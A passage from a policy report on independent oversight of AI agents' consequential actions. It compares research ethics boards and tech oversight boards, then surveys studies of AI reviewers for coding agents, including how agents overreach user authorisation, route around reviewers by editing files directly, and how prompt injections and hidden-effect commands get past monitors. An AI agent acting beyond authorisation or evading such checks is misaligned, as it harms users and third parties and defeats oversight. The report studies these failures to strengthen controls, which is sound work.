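Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Exposure can evidently put a lenient board out of business, which gives other boards a commercial reason to be careful. But Coast was exposed by an undercover operation that Congress had requested.

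Commercial boards' share of the studies reviewed has since grown, from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO figures cited in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a July 2026 brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Two companies, Advarra and WCG, now handle nearly all the American drug trials that go to for-profit boards. The brief warns that private equity investors may add to the pressure to approve studies quickly. It presents this as a conflict of interest and has no figures showing that participants in those studies came to more harm.

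With only two large companies, clients have less room to shop for a lenient reviewer. A big company can also withstand losing one client. But a regulator would struggle to close either one, because thousands of studies would need a new board at once.

The best argument for commercial boards is speed, as in the rare-disease case that IFP reported. Hasty review also isn't limited to companies backed by private equity. Kutz mentions a 1996 GAO report that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. University boards have conflicts of interest too, because their institutions want the grants. Arnold Ventures accepts that these boards often lack resources.

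Accreditation is another possible defence. An outside association inspects boards' procedures and certifies the boards that meet its standards. Arnold Ventures wants Congress to consider whether such programmes could help to oversee boards. But without a validated measure of how well boards protect people, an accreditor can certify only their procedures. Investigators could use GAO's method to test whether accredited boards protect people better, by sending the same dangerous protocol to 50 accredited boards and 50 others. The number of approvals in each group would be better evidence than a certificate.

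### Ethics boards at technology companies

Commercial research boards at least have a legal power to refuse, which most technology companies' ethics boards lack. Schuett and colleagues describe two company boards that ended badly.

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI in 2019. Employees petitioned against two of the members, another member publicly resigned, and Google dissolved the council a week after announcing it. Google had chosen the members and could abolish the council when those choices drew objections.

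Axon's board lasted three years. In June 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first showing it to the board or giving the board a chance to refuse it. The resignations drew attention to the drones but also removed the people most willing to object. Axon's replacement council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

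Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, has much stronger protection. Meta pays into a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the members. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The Oversight Board's *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* says Facebook could not fire members for decisions it disliked. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board had made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta by July 2026. It also reports that, by the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations at least in part.

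Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, agrees that the board has become meaningfully independent, but points out that its decisions have force only while Meta accepts that they do. The board's remit is also narrow, excluding political advertising and the ranking of posts in users' feeds (*The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*). A retailer could likewise look accountable by giving a board full authority over the wording of its reminder letters but none over disconnections.

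Meta's board would also be too slow to review agents' actions. Electricity retailers in New South Wales disconnect 200 homes in about four days. The board usually rules after Meta has acted, which would be too late for a household that had already lost power. PC Gamer's *Meta-funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire* puts Meta's funding of the board at $280 million over five years, or up to $1.4 million per decision, though the board also advises on policy.

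Several members now recommend lessons from the board to AI companies. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's criticism that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. The households are in an even weaker position because they are not users. Board members know from experience how the board works, but they also have an interest in its reputation, so their praise should count for less than what they concede about its shortcomings. Yoshino and Lemos call the board "a work in progress".

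According to Schuett and colleagues, management can disband an internal board at will, whereas a contract can make an external board's decisions binding. But if the company ignores a decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The retailer could still cut off the power and pay the damages. The board would be harder to ignore if the meters' software required its signature, as in the system adapted from Salfeld-Nebgen.

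### Outside auditors

Reuters reported this month that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. These auditors would examine companies, not single actions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such work as checking developers' safety and security claims, and evaluating their systems and practices, with deep access to confidential information. An auditor might find that the maker of the retailer's agent tests it badly, but would never see the list of 3,000 homes.

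Auditors can also depend on the companies they examine. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not choose their own safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. If the retailer had to compensate a family for a death, its insurer would have good reason to ask about oxygen machines. The insurer would have much less reason to ask about harms that nobody is legally required to compensate, such as a frightening night in the dark.

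### Separating the principal from its reviewers

With pooled funding, the retailer would not pay its reviewers directly. Every energy retailer would pay a levy into a fund based on its number of customers, and the fund would pay reviewers the same for a refusal as for an approval. Meta's trust works partly like this because Meta cannot take back money it has paid in, but Meta alone still decides whether to add more. In Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair announces money to last through 2028 and praises Meta's leadership. Under a levy, no single retailer could threaten to withhold the next payment, although the industry could still lobby to reduce the levy. A legislature would have to impose it, because the retailers that most disliked the reviewers' decisions would leave a voluntary fund.

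Random assignment would prevent applicants from choosing their reviewer. Suppose nine boards each approve 5% of dangerous plans and a tenth approves 60%. If retailers can choose, those that know the boards and are in a hurry will use the tenth.

| How a plan reaches a board | Chance of approval for a dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| The retailer chooses the most lenient board | 60% |
| A regulator assigns a board at random | 10.5% |
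| Random assignment, but the retailer can try up to three boards | About 29% |

The last figure assumes that the boards decide independently. Random assignment also stops boards from gaining business by being lenient, though the tenth board would still need retraining or closing. A randomly chosen board may know nothing about a specialised subject such as medical equipment, so the draw for those cases should include only boards with the right expertise. The regulator would have to receive every application and make the draw itself.

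As the table shows, the draw loses much of its value if a retailer can withdraw a plan and enter it again. Retailers should therefore disclose in each application any earlier refusals and any plans they withdrew after a board raised concerns. In GAO's test, the boards apparently knew nothing of one another's views. When investigators later spoke to one that had objected, somebody there asked, "Did somebody else approve it?" Disclosure could lead the next board to defer to a mistaken refusal, so that board could record its own opinion before reading the refusal. The regulator should keep the register of refusals and penalise concealment, because retailers have an incentive to hide them.

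Fixed terms protect reviewers who make unpopular decisions. Yoshino and Lemos want members to be removable only for cause, and terms to be staggered so that a company cannot replace everyone at once. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, for giving its trustees only one-year terms. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority to remove a member and never allow removal over the substance of a decision. Lawfare proposes similar protection, modelled on independent government agencies, for people who oversee safety inside AI companies.

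If terms are renewable, a member who wants another may try to please whoever grants it. A single long term would avoid this. Fixed terms also give members no protection if the company can abolish the board, as Google did, so a law should guarantee the board's existence as well as its members' terms.

Published reasons would let outsiders see whether a board had considered the danger or merely repeated the retailer's application. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions, as Just Security notes, so people outside the company cannot judge how strict it is. The retailer's board would have to leave out anything that identified a household or its illnesses. Retailers could also use published figures on each board's approvals to choose a lenient one, so regulators should first require that boards be assigned at random. They could then make publication a condition of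 a board's licence.

Appeals can correct bad decisions, but if only the retailer can appeal, they can also let more dangerous plans go ahead. Suppose a board wrongly approves 20% of dangerous plans, the retailer appeals against every refusal, and the appeal panel wrongly overturns 20% of the correct refusals. The share of dangerous plans that go ahead rises from 20% to 36%, because the panel hears only cases the retailer has lost. Households should be able to appeal against approvals too, and the power should stay on until the panel decides. Most households would not know about the case in time, so an ombudsman such as EWON would need the right to appeal for them.

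The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users of online platforms a comparable route through dispute settlement bodies. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares these bodies with Meta's board and finds the board's independence limited and its jurisdiction narrow. Energy retailers would be unlikely to offer outsiders an appeal that delayed the retailers' own plans, so legislation would have to create this right too.

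None of these remedies stops the retailer from controlling what the board sees. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents. They recommend combining several sources and cross-checking the important facts. For the disconnections, the board should get the medical register directly from whoever maintains it, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, and be able to phone a sample of the homes. The regulator would have to give the board these powers and prohibit the plan from going ahead while the retailer is withholding records.

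Even when reports reach a board, someone has to read them. According to Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional inquiry that led to GAO's test, the inquiry began after another commercial board, Copernicus, let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud it had already received.

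## How well people and AI reviewers stop dangerous agent actions

People who supervise AI agents can also overlook a warning in front of them, as Copernicus did. A coding agent may send its user dozens of approval prompts, most of them about harmless commands. After a while the user develops approval fatigue and stops reading them closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by letting an AI reviewer answer the prompts instead, and Anthropic has compared its reviewer with people.

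### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user first by default, but in auto mode an AI reviewer decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode was the default for most subscribers and reported the experiment that supported the change. Auto mode has since become the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

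Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

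The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only the testers or only auto mode stopped a command, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| AI reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, so adding a person to the AI reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the AI reviewer missed were probably harder for people too.

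Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also reflect that testers who clicked through quickly reached more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Some testers may not have understood what the commands would do.

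The setting may have made people careless. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer at the retailer who was about to cut off 3,000 homes would have more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands in the test were also clearly dangerous, and a real mistake may be much less obvious.

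Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, and published the findings to justify a decision about its own product. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the AI reviewer refused harmless commands in this experiment.

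These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, so the experiment is good evidence against relying on a stream of approval prompts. It is much weaker evidence about a research ethics board, whose members read a few cases at length and have no task of their own to finish. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of bad actions would be worth $100 only if the possible loss exceeded about $880,000.

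### Single prompts and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported 93%. But when Claude presents plans for approval, users reject them 39% of the time.

This seems to favour the way research boards work, since a board reviews one protocol instead of approving each injection. For example, the landlord's campaign against the protected tenant would be easier to recognise in a plan than in separate inspection notices.

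However, a programmer may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as because it uses the wrong database or because reading it suggested a simpler design. Most single prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate could be close to correct. People who ask for plans may also be more careful, or have harder tasks. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for half the testers and in a single prompt for the other half, then count how many in each group stopped it.

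Even if plans did better in that test, someone would still have to check that the agent followed the approved plan. An AI reviewer, which would not get tired, could do this at the retailer by comparing every command with the board's conditions.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

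The difference agrees with the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more actions that could cause serious damage, so manual review could look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

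Users often weaken manual review before a session begins. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Annoyance is a sensible reason to reduce prompts, but at the retailer, the person annoyed by the checks would be turning off something that protected the households.

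### OpenAI's Auto-review and the load on a panel

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but cannot freely use the network. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Under Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second AI agent decides whether to give that approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the results with a snapshot from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

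OpenAI tested the reviewer mostly on invented cases because dangerous actions are rare in its traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by certain kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The refusal rate for prompt injection drops to 90.2% when the test includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses minor.

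On a third test, the reviewer scored 96.1%. This test counted a success if the reviewer would have refused any action in a harmful sequence, which is lenient when the first action does the damage. For example, a reviewer that let an agent cut off people's electricity but refused to let it delete the log afterwards would still succeed.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests it will rarely interrupt people, but is weak evidence that the approvals were right, since users approve almost everything.

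Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In testing, human and AI attackers sometimes misled it into approving commands. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm done inside, and it may miss a model that is hiding its intentions behind a harmless-looking request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can ask for one retry of a refused action. The reviewer then considers the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

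If a panel of five people reviewed OpenAI's 720 requests instead, spending half an hour on each, the work would take 1,800 person-hours, or nine 40-hour weeks for the whole panel. Reviewing only the seven refusals would take 17.5 person-hours, or one afternoon. An AI reviewer could therefore make a human board practical, even for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

If any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, the panel would not see them. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous actions in practice and refuses only dangerous ones, it will approve about one dangerous action for every nine it refuses. The panel could check a random 36 of the approvals, which would take another 90 person-hours. If one of the 713 was dangerous, that check would have only a one-in-twenty chance of including it.

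Random checks help measure a reviewer's error rate over several months, but they are a poor way to stop a particular disaster. The panel should therefore review actions that could do serious harm, such as the 3,000 disconnections, whatever the AI reviewer decides.

### Why tests found false approval rates of 17% and 81%

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something dangerous. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards refusing. If it refuses, a second stage considers the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

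Anthropic tested this system on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached and an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer wrongly approved about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also refused 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

The first stage alone had a lower false approval rate, 6.6%, but refused 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage avoided about 800 false refusals in 10,000 actions but more than doubled the false approval rate. This trade-off makes sense for programmers, who might otherwise turn the reviewer off. OpenAI made a similar choice with a separate AI code reviewer, accepting that it would catch somewhat less because people bypass tools that raise too many false alarms. The retailer should not be able to bypass its reviewer, so a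 stricter setting would suit the disconnections, with people examining whatever the first stage flagged.

A stress test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 ordinary requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests were often vague about their targets, and each had similar targets nearby that were not part of the task. The researchers checked 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

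Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the AI reviewer. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, on the reasoning that programmers can see and reverse them later. When an agent could not find the proper command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly, which bypassed the reviewer. Of the actions it did review, the reviewer let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and refused 31.9% of the authorised ones.

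An agent at the retailer could use a similar route without intending to evade review. If it could not send a disconnection command, it might change the account list that the metering system reads every night. A reviewer needs to watch everything that can switch off a meter, including edits to that list.

Auto mode also missed small errors more often than large ones. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it used the broadest description, though the mix of tasks explains part of this gap. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer treated large batches as risky but did not check whether each target belonged to the request. For example, such a reviewer might flag a list of 3,000 homes for its length without detecting that one home should not be on it.

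The available tests give very different figures for people and AI reviewers.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous or unauthorised actions allowed | Acceptable actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | People | 86.4% of 1,053 | No figure |
| The same commands | Auto mode | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Anthropic's real cases | Auto mode | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues' cases of overreach | Auto-review | 9.7% | 0.9%, in a separate sample of requests that users had approved |
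| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Auto mode | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the reviewer saw | Auto mode | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

The 17% and 81% can both be right because Anthropic's cases came from real work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of Ji and colleagues' 115 false approvals, and without it their rate would be 64%. They used an AI model to judge the actions, and a person who checked a random sample of 50 agreed with it on 44. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that some risky actions might pass when the user's intent was ambiguous.

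Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with invented attacks before and after the changes, and the share that got past it fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of these attacks, so it could not have tailored the changes to them. Because the attacks were deliberate, the results do not show how the improved reviewer would handle the vague requests in the stress test.

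Another test in Anthropic's August announcement is limited evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode. All the attempts failed, and only 0.09% succeeded on average when the reviewer was off. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wanted more independent confirmation of this result.

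### Commands whose effects the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can fully understand a request and still approve something harmful if the command does more than its name suggests. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with 102 tasks in which a user asked an agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

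In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In one task, the user asked for a database update, and the command for it also deleted three tables. In another, a project deployment tool overwrote the original code. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, and nothing in their wording showed that they would cause damage.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval system. Wu and colleagues ran the two systems in different software, so the comparison is approximate. They also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer, so the results may not hold for the version Anthropic's customers use.

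Caper runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and gives a short report to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In its developers' tests, Caper replaced the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, using the same AI models. The harm rate on tasks with hidden effects fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the matching safe tasks.

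Stricter judgement worked badly when the reviewer had no report of effects. Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the whole conversation but no such report, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous tasks. The researchers designed both Caper and the tasks with hidden effects, and they did not test Caper against an attacker who knew how it worked. Still, the results on the twins make it fairly clear that missing information caused many of the errors.

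The retailer cannot test a disconnection in a sandbox, but it could do a trial run that identifies which meters the command would reach, without sending it, and compares them with the medical register. The reviewer would then receive a list of the people at risk along with the command. This would be much more useful than a line of code and the number 3,000, though it would miss anyone not on the register.

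### Reviewers from the same maker

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written changes on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code, got no review. When changes were reviewed, AI agents usually did most of the reviewing.

A reviewer made by the same company as the agent could be lenient or have the same blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 248,641 AI-written code changes that had received an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some changes receiving both kinds of review.

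Three of the four reviewers compared wrote 58% to 65% more comments on average when reviewing work by their own product, while the fourth, OpenAI's Codex, showed almost no difference. Reviewers that simply approved their own product's work would be expected to write fewer comments. However, the differences were small for typical changes and came mainly from a minority of changes with very many comments. The changes also differed in size, language and project, so the results cannot show whether any reviewer treated its own product's work more strictly or more gently.

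The study compared products rather than their makers, so it counted two products from one company as different. Products from different companies may use the same underlying AI model. The data also did not show which changes contained errors, and a reviewer could write ten comments about style but miss the line that sends the wrong customer list.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known faults in code and comparing how many a reviewer finds when it is based on the same model, a related model or an independent one. A regulator could run the same experiment with lists of homes before letting a retailer use one company for both jobs. Using a reviewer from a different maker would not be enough on its own. In the tests with hidden effects, an OpenAI model reviewed an agent running on another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and failed to stop most of the harm.

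### Actions that the user asked for

Auto mode and Auto-review mainly protect the user from the agent. Anthropic found that in most of the false approvals it examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a code change, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

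A reviewer that always judged the manager's consent correctly would stop an agent from disconnecting homes by mistake, but it would not protect households if the manager had asked the agent to disconnect them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a user's instructions authorise some actions that their reviewers would otherwise block. Anthropic's current configuration guide divides the reviewer's prohibitions into soft and hard ones, and a message that directly and specifically describes an action overrides the soft ones. For example, a request to overwrite the history of a particular branch authorises Claude to do so, whereas a request to tidy the repository does not. OpenAI (2026) says that its reviewer may approve "high-risk actions with sufficient level of user authorization". A manager who typed "disconnect the 3,000 homes on this list tonight" would be giving the kind of clear instruction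 that these reviewers check for.

This is a good rule for a programmer's own files, because people should be able to delete their own work and a reviewer that kept overruling them would be useless. The rule fails when the action would harm someone else.

Some existing rules help outsiders. Anthropic's hard prohibitions apply whatever the user wants, and the only built-in one covers sending private data to outside destinations. Its soft prohibitions cover actions such as damaging shared systems or other people's computing jobs. Organisations can add their own hard prohibitions, and administrators can block particular commands. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

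The retailer could similarly prohibit its agent from disconnecting any home on the medical register. But the retailer could also remove that rule, and the rule would protect only against a danger somebody had already thought of. An independent reviewer would have to judge the risk itself, as a research ethics board does. Tests of AI models on research protocols come closer to that kind of judgement than tests on computer commands.

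The published success rates of 89% and 90.3% do not show how often an AI reviewer would stop a principal who clearly wanted to do something dangerous to other people. Ji and colleagues counted an action as unsafe when it went beyond the user's request, and Anthropic's study of real sessions left out harm that the user had explicitly requested.

The method of safe twins could be adapted to test whether a reviewer checks more than the manager's wishes. In both versions of a case, the manager would give the same clear order to disconnect a list of homes, and the reviewer would have the same access to the medical register. Only one list would include a home with an oxygen machine. A reviewer that approved both orders would fail this test, and one that refused both would be of no use to the retailer.

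## How language models perform when they review research ethics

AI reviewers of coding agents mostly check whether the user gave permission, while a research ethics board judges whether a risk is acceptable. The closest test of whether an AI model could do a board's job is how well language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, review research protocols.

Ethics review takes at least three abilities. The first is finding missing items, such as the date of the retailer's last check of the medical register. The second is spotting ethical issues, such as the likelihood that some of the homes will contain newborn babies, even though the application never mentions children. The third is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, such as whether collecting the debts justifies a one-in-10,000 chance of a death in each home. A model could find every missing item and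 ethical issue in the retailer's plan and still wrongly approve it.

### The Chat-IRB proposal

In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) ask whether AI could make a committee's decisions itself. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) instead propose a model that would help a board but leave the decision to its members.

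Developers would further train, or fine-tune, an existing language model, first on regulations and writing on research ethics, then on one board's own policies, past protocols, minutes and decision letters. The model would also search a database of these documents as it worked, so that board members could see which rule or earlier case an answer was based on. It would have four functions, each meant to address a known weakness of boards.

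| Function | What the model would do | Weakness it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Look for missing or contradictory information and possible breaches of the rules, and suggest exempt, expedited or full-board review | Delays from poor applications and small staffs; similar studies sent to different levels of review |
| Preliminary review | Summarise the study, list relevant precedents and draft a tentative assessment of risks and benefits | Overworked reviewers |
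| Consistency checking | Compare a proposed decision with earlier ones and ask for reasons where they differ | Contradictory or unexplained decisions, and no usable record of past ones |
| Decision support | Answer members' questions during a meeting, citing rules, cases and research | Complicated law and slow searches for precedents |

Researchers could use the screening function on their own drafts. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* describes an existing tool that points out major inconsistencies and suggests whether a study may be exempt before the official review. Boards were slower to adopt such tools. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Kusterbeck (2025) reports that Joel Seah, a co-author of the proposal, said boards did not yet use generative AI in their reviews.

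Chat-IRB would save reading time, but cases would still have to wait because people would decide each one. If it cut a board's time per case from 45 minutes to ten, reviewing the roughly 54 home disconnections a day in New South Wales would still take nine hours. A new board for AI agents would also have no past decisions to train a model on. It could start with invented cases, as IEEE suggests for company boards, but the model would learn the views of whoever wrote the answers.

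Confidentiality is another problem, because protocols often contain sensitive material. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that a board could run a smaller, open model on its own servers. The retailer's board would need similar protection before it let a model read the medical register.

### Finding missing items

A model has to extract information from a protocol correctly before it can identify what is missing. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the main facts from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. They wrote tailored instructions for each task and ran each task ten times, and one person compared the results with the original documents.

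GPT-4o and GPT-4 both got the study design and the participants' risks and benefits right in all ten runs. GPT-4o summarised the aims and background accurately in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the other summaries were partly accurate. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japan, "BS" marks a close copy of the original cancer drug, so a reviewer who relied on the summary could have looked up the safety record of the wrong product. Repeating a task ten times shows how stable a model's answers are, but not how the model would do on other protocols.

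GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It listed the same two benefits to participants every time when the instructions were tailored, but between three and eight when they were ordinary. The longer lists included the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks, which are safeguards more than benefits. A padded list could make a dangerous study look worthwhile. A retailer that wrote its reviewer's instructions could get the same effect, even by accident, so the board should write them.

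*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a task closer to the routine work of a British committee's office. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot use 32 standard questions to check the participant information sheets in six clinical trial applications against the Health Research Authority's standards. Two reviewers assessed the models' answers blind.

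Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the standards and made up the least. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude took about 7 minutes, ChatGPT 14 and Copilot 23. Six applications are too few to show which product is best, but the differences are large enough that a board should test a model before relying on it. If a model could check the paperwork dependably, an English committee would have more of its 45 minutes to discuss the dangers of the study.

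Available products may be much weaker than the models in these tests. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Cobb and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary findings by Kwon and colleagues on 42 AI applications for preparing IRB submissions. Developers had trained only four of them specifically for IRB work, and had trained one of those four on a single consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe a board's role, the research it reviews and the standard requirements for informed consent.

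### Spotting ethical issues

A checklist helps a model find omissions, but some dangers don't appear on any checklist. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early test in which four language models each found several ethical issues in seven case studies but also missed important ones. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarises a test in which three AI platforms reviewed ten cases and identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable groups and breaches of clinical guidelines.

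*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison, though it covers only one proposal. A research group wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about beauty products, made by or for young girls, and study how their language had changed since 2020. Two trained ethicists each reviewed the 1,700-word proposal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times under nearly the same instructions. The table shows how many reports raised each of several main issues.

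| Issue | Ethicists (2 reports) | GPT-4o (5 reports) | Claude (5 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for not asking for consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in choosing subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Whether this is research on people at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten. Only three were the same, so together they raised 12 different issues. On average, a model's report contained about six of those 12, slightly more than one ethicist found and far fewer than the other. Because the two ethicists agreed on so little, their combined list is a rough standard. The models also made a sensible point about data security that both ethicists had missed.

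Running a model repeatedly did not reveal what it had missed. All five GPT-4o reports discussed bias in choosing subjects, but none of Claude's did, and a sixth Claude report would probably have missed it too. The retailer's board might therefore learn more by asking two different models than by asking one model twice.

Only an ethicist questioned whether the study counted as research on people, which determines whether a board has authority over it. The models' instructions to review the proposal may have led them to treat review as necessary. An AI reviewer that does the same would be a poor choice for deciding which of an agent's actions should go to the board.

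Every model report listed between six and nine issues, most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the usual length of a model's answer than on the proposal. If they are right, a model might also find eight issues in a harmless study. They point out that a good review may raise none, and the institution's own board had approved this study as exempt after its staff checked the precautions. Seah, in an interview published as SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB?*, argues that delay is justified when a model finds a real concern that the board had overlooked. Somebody would still have to read all the issues in the report to find that concern.

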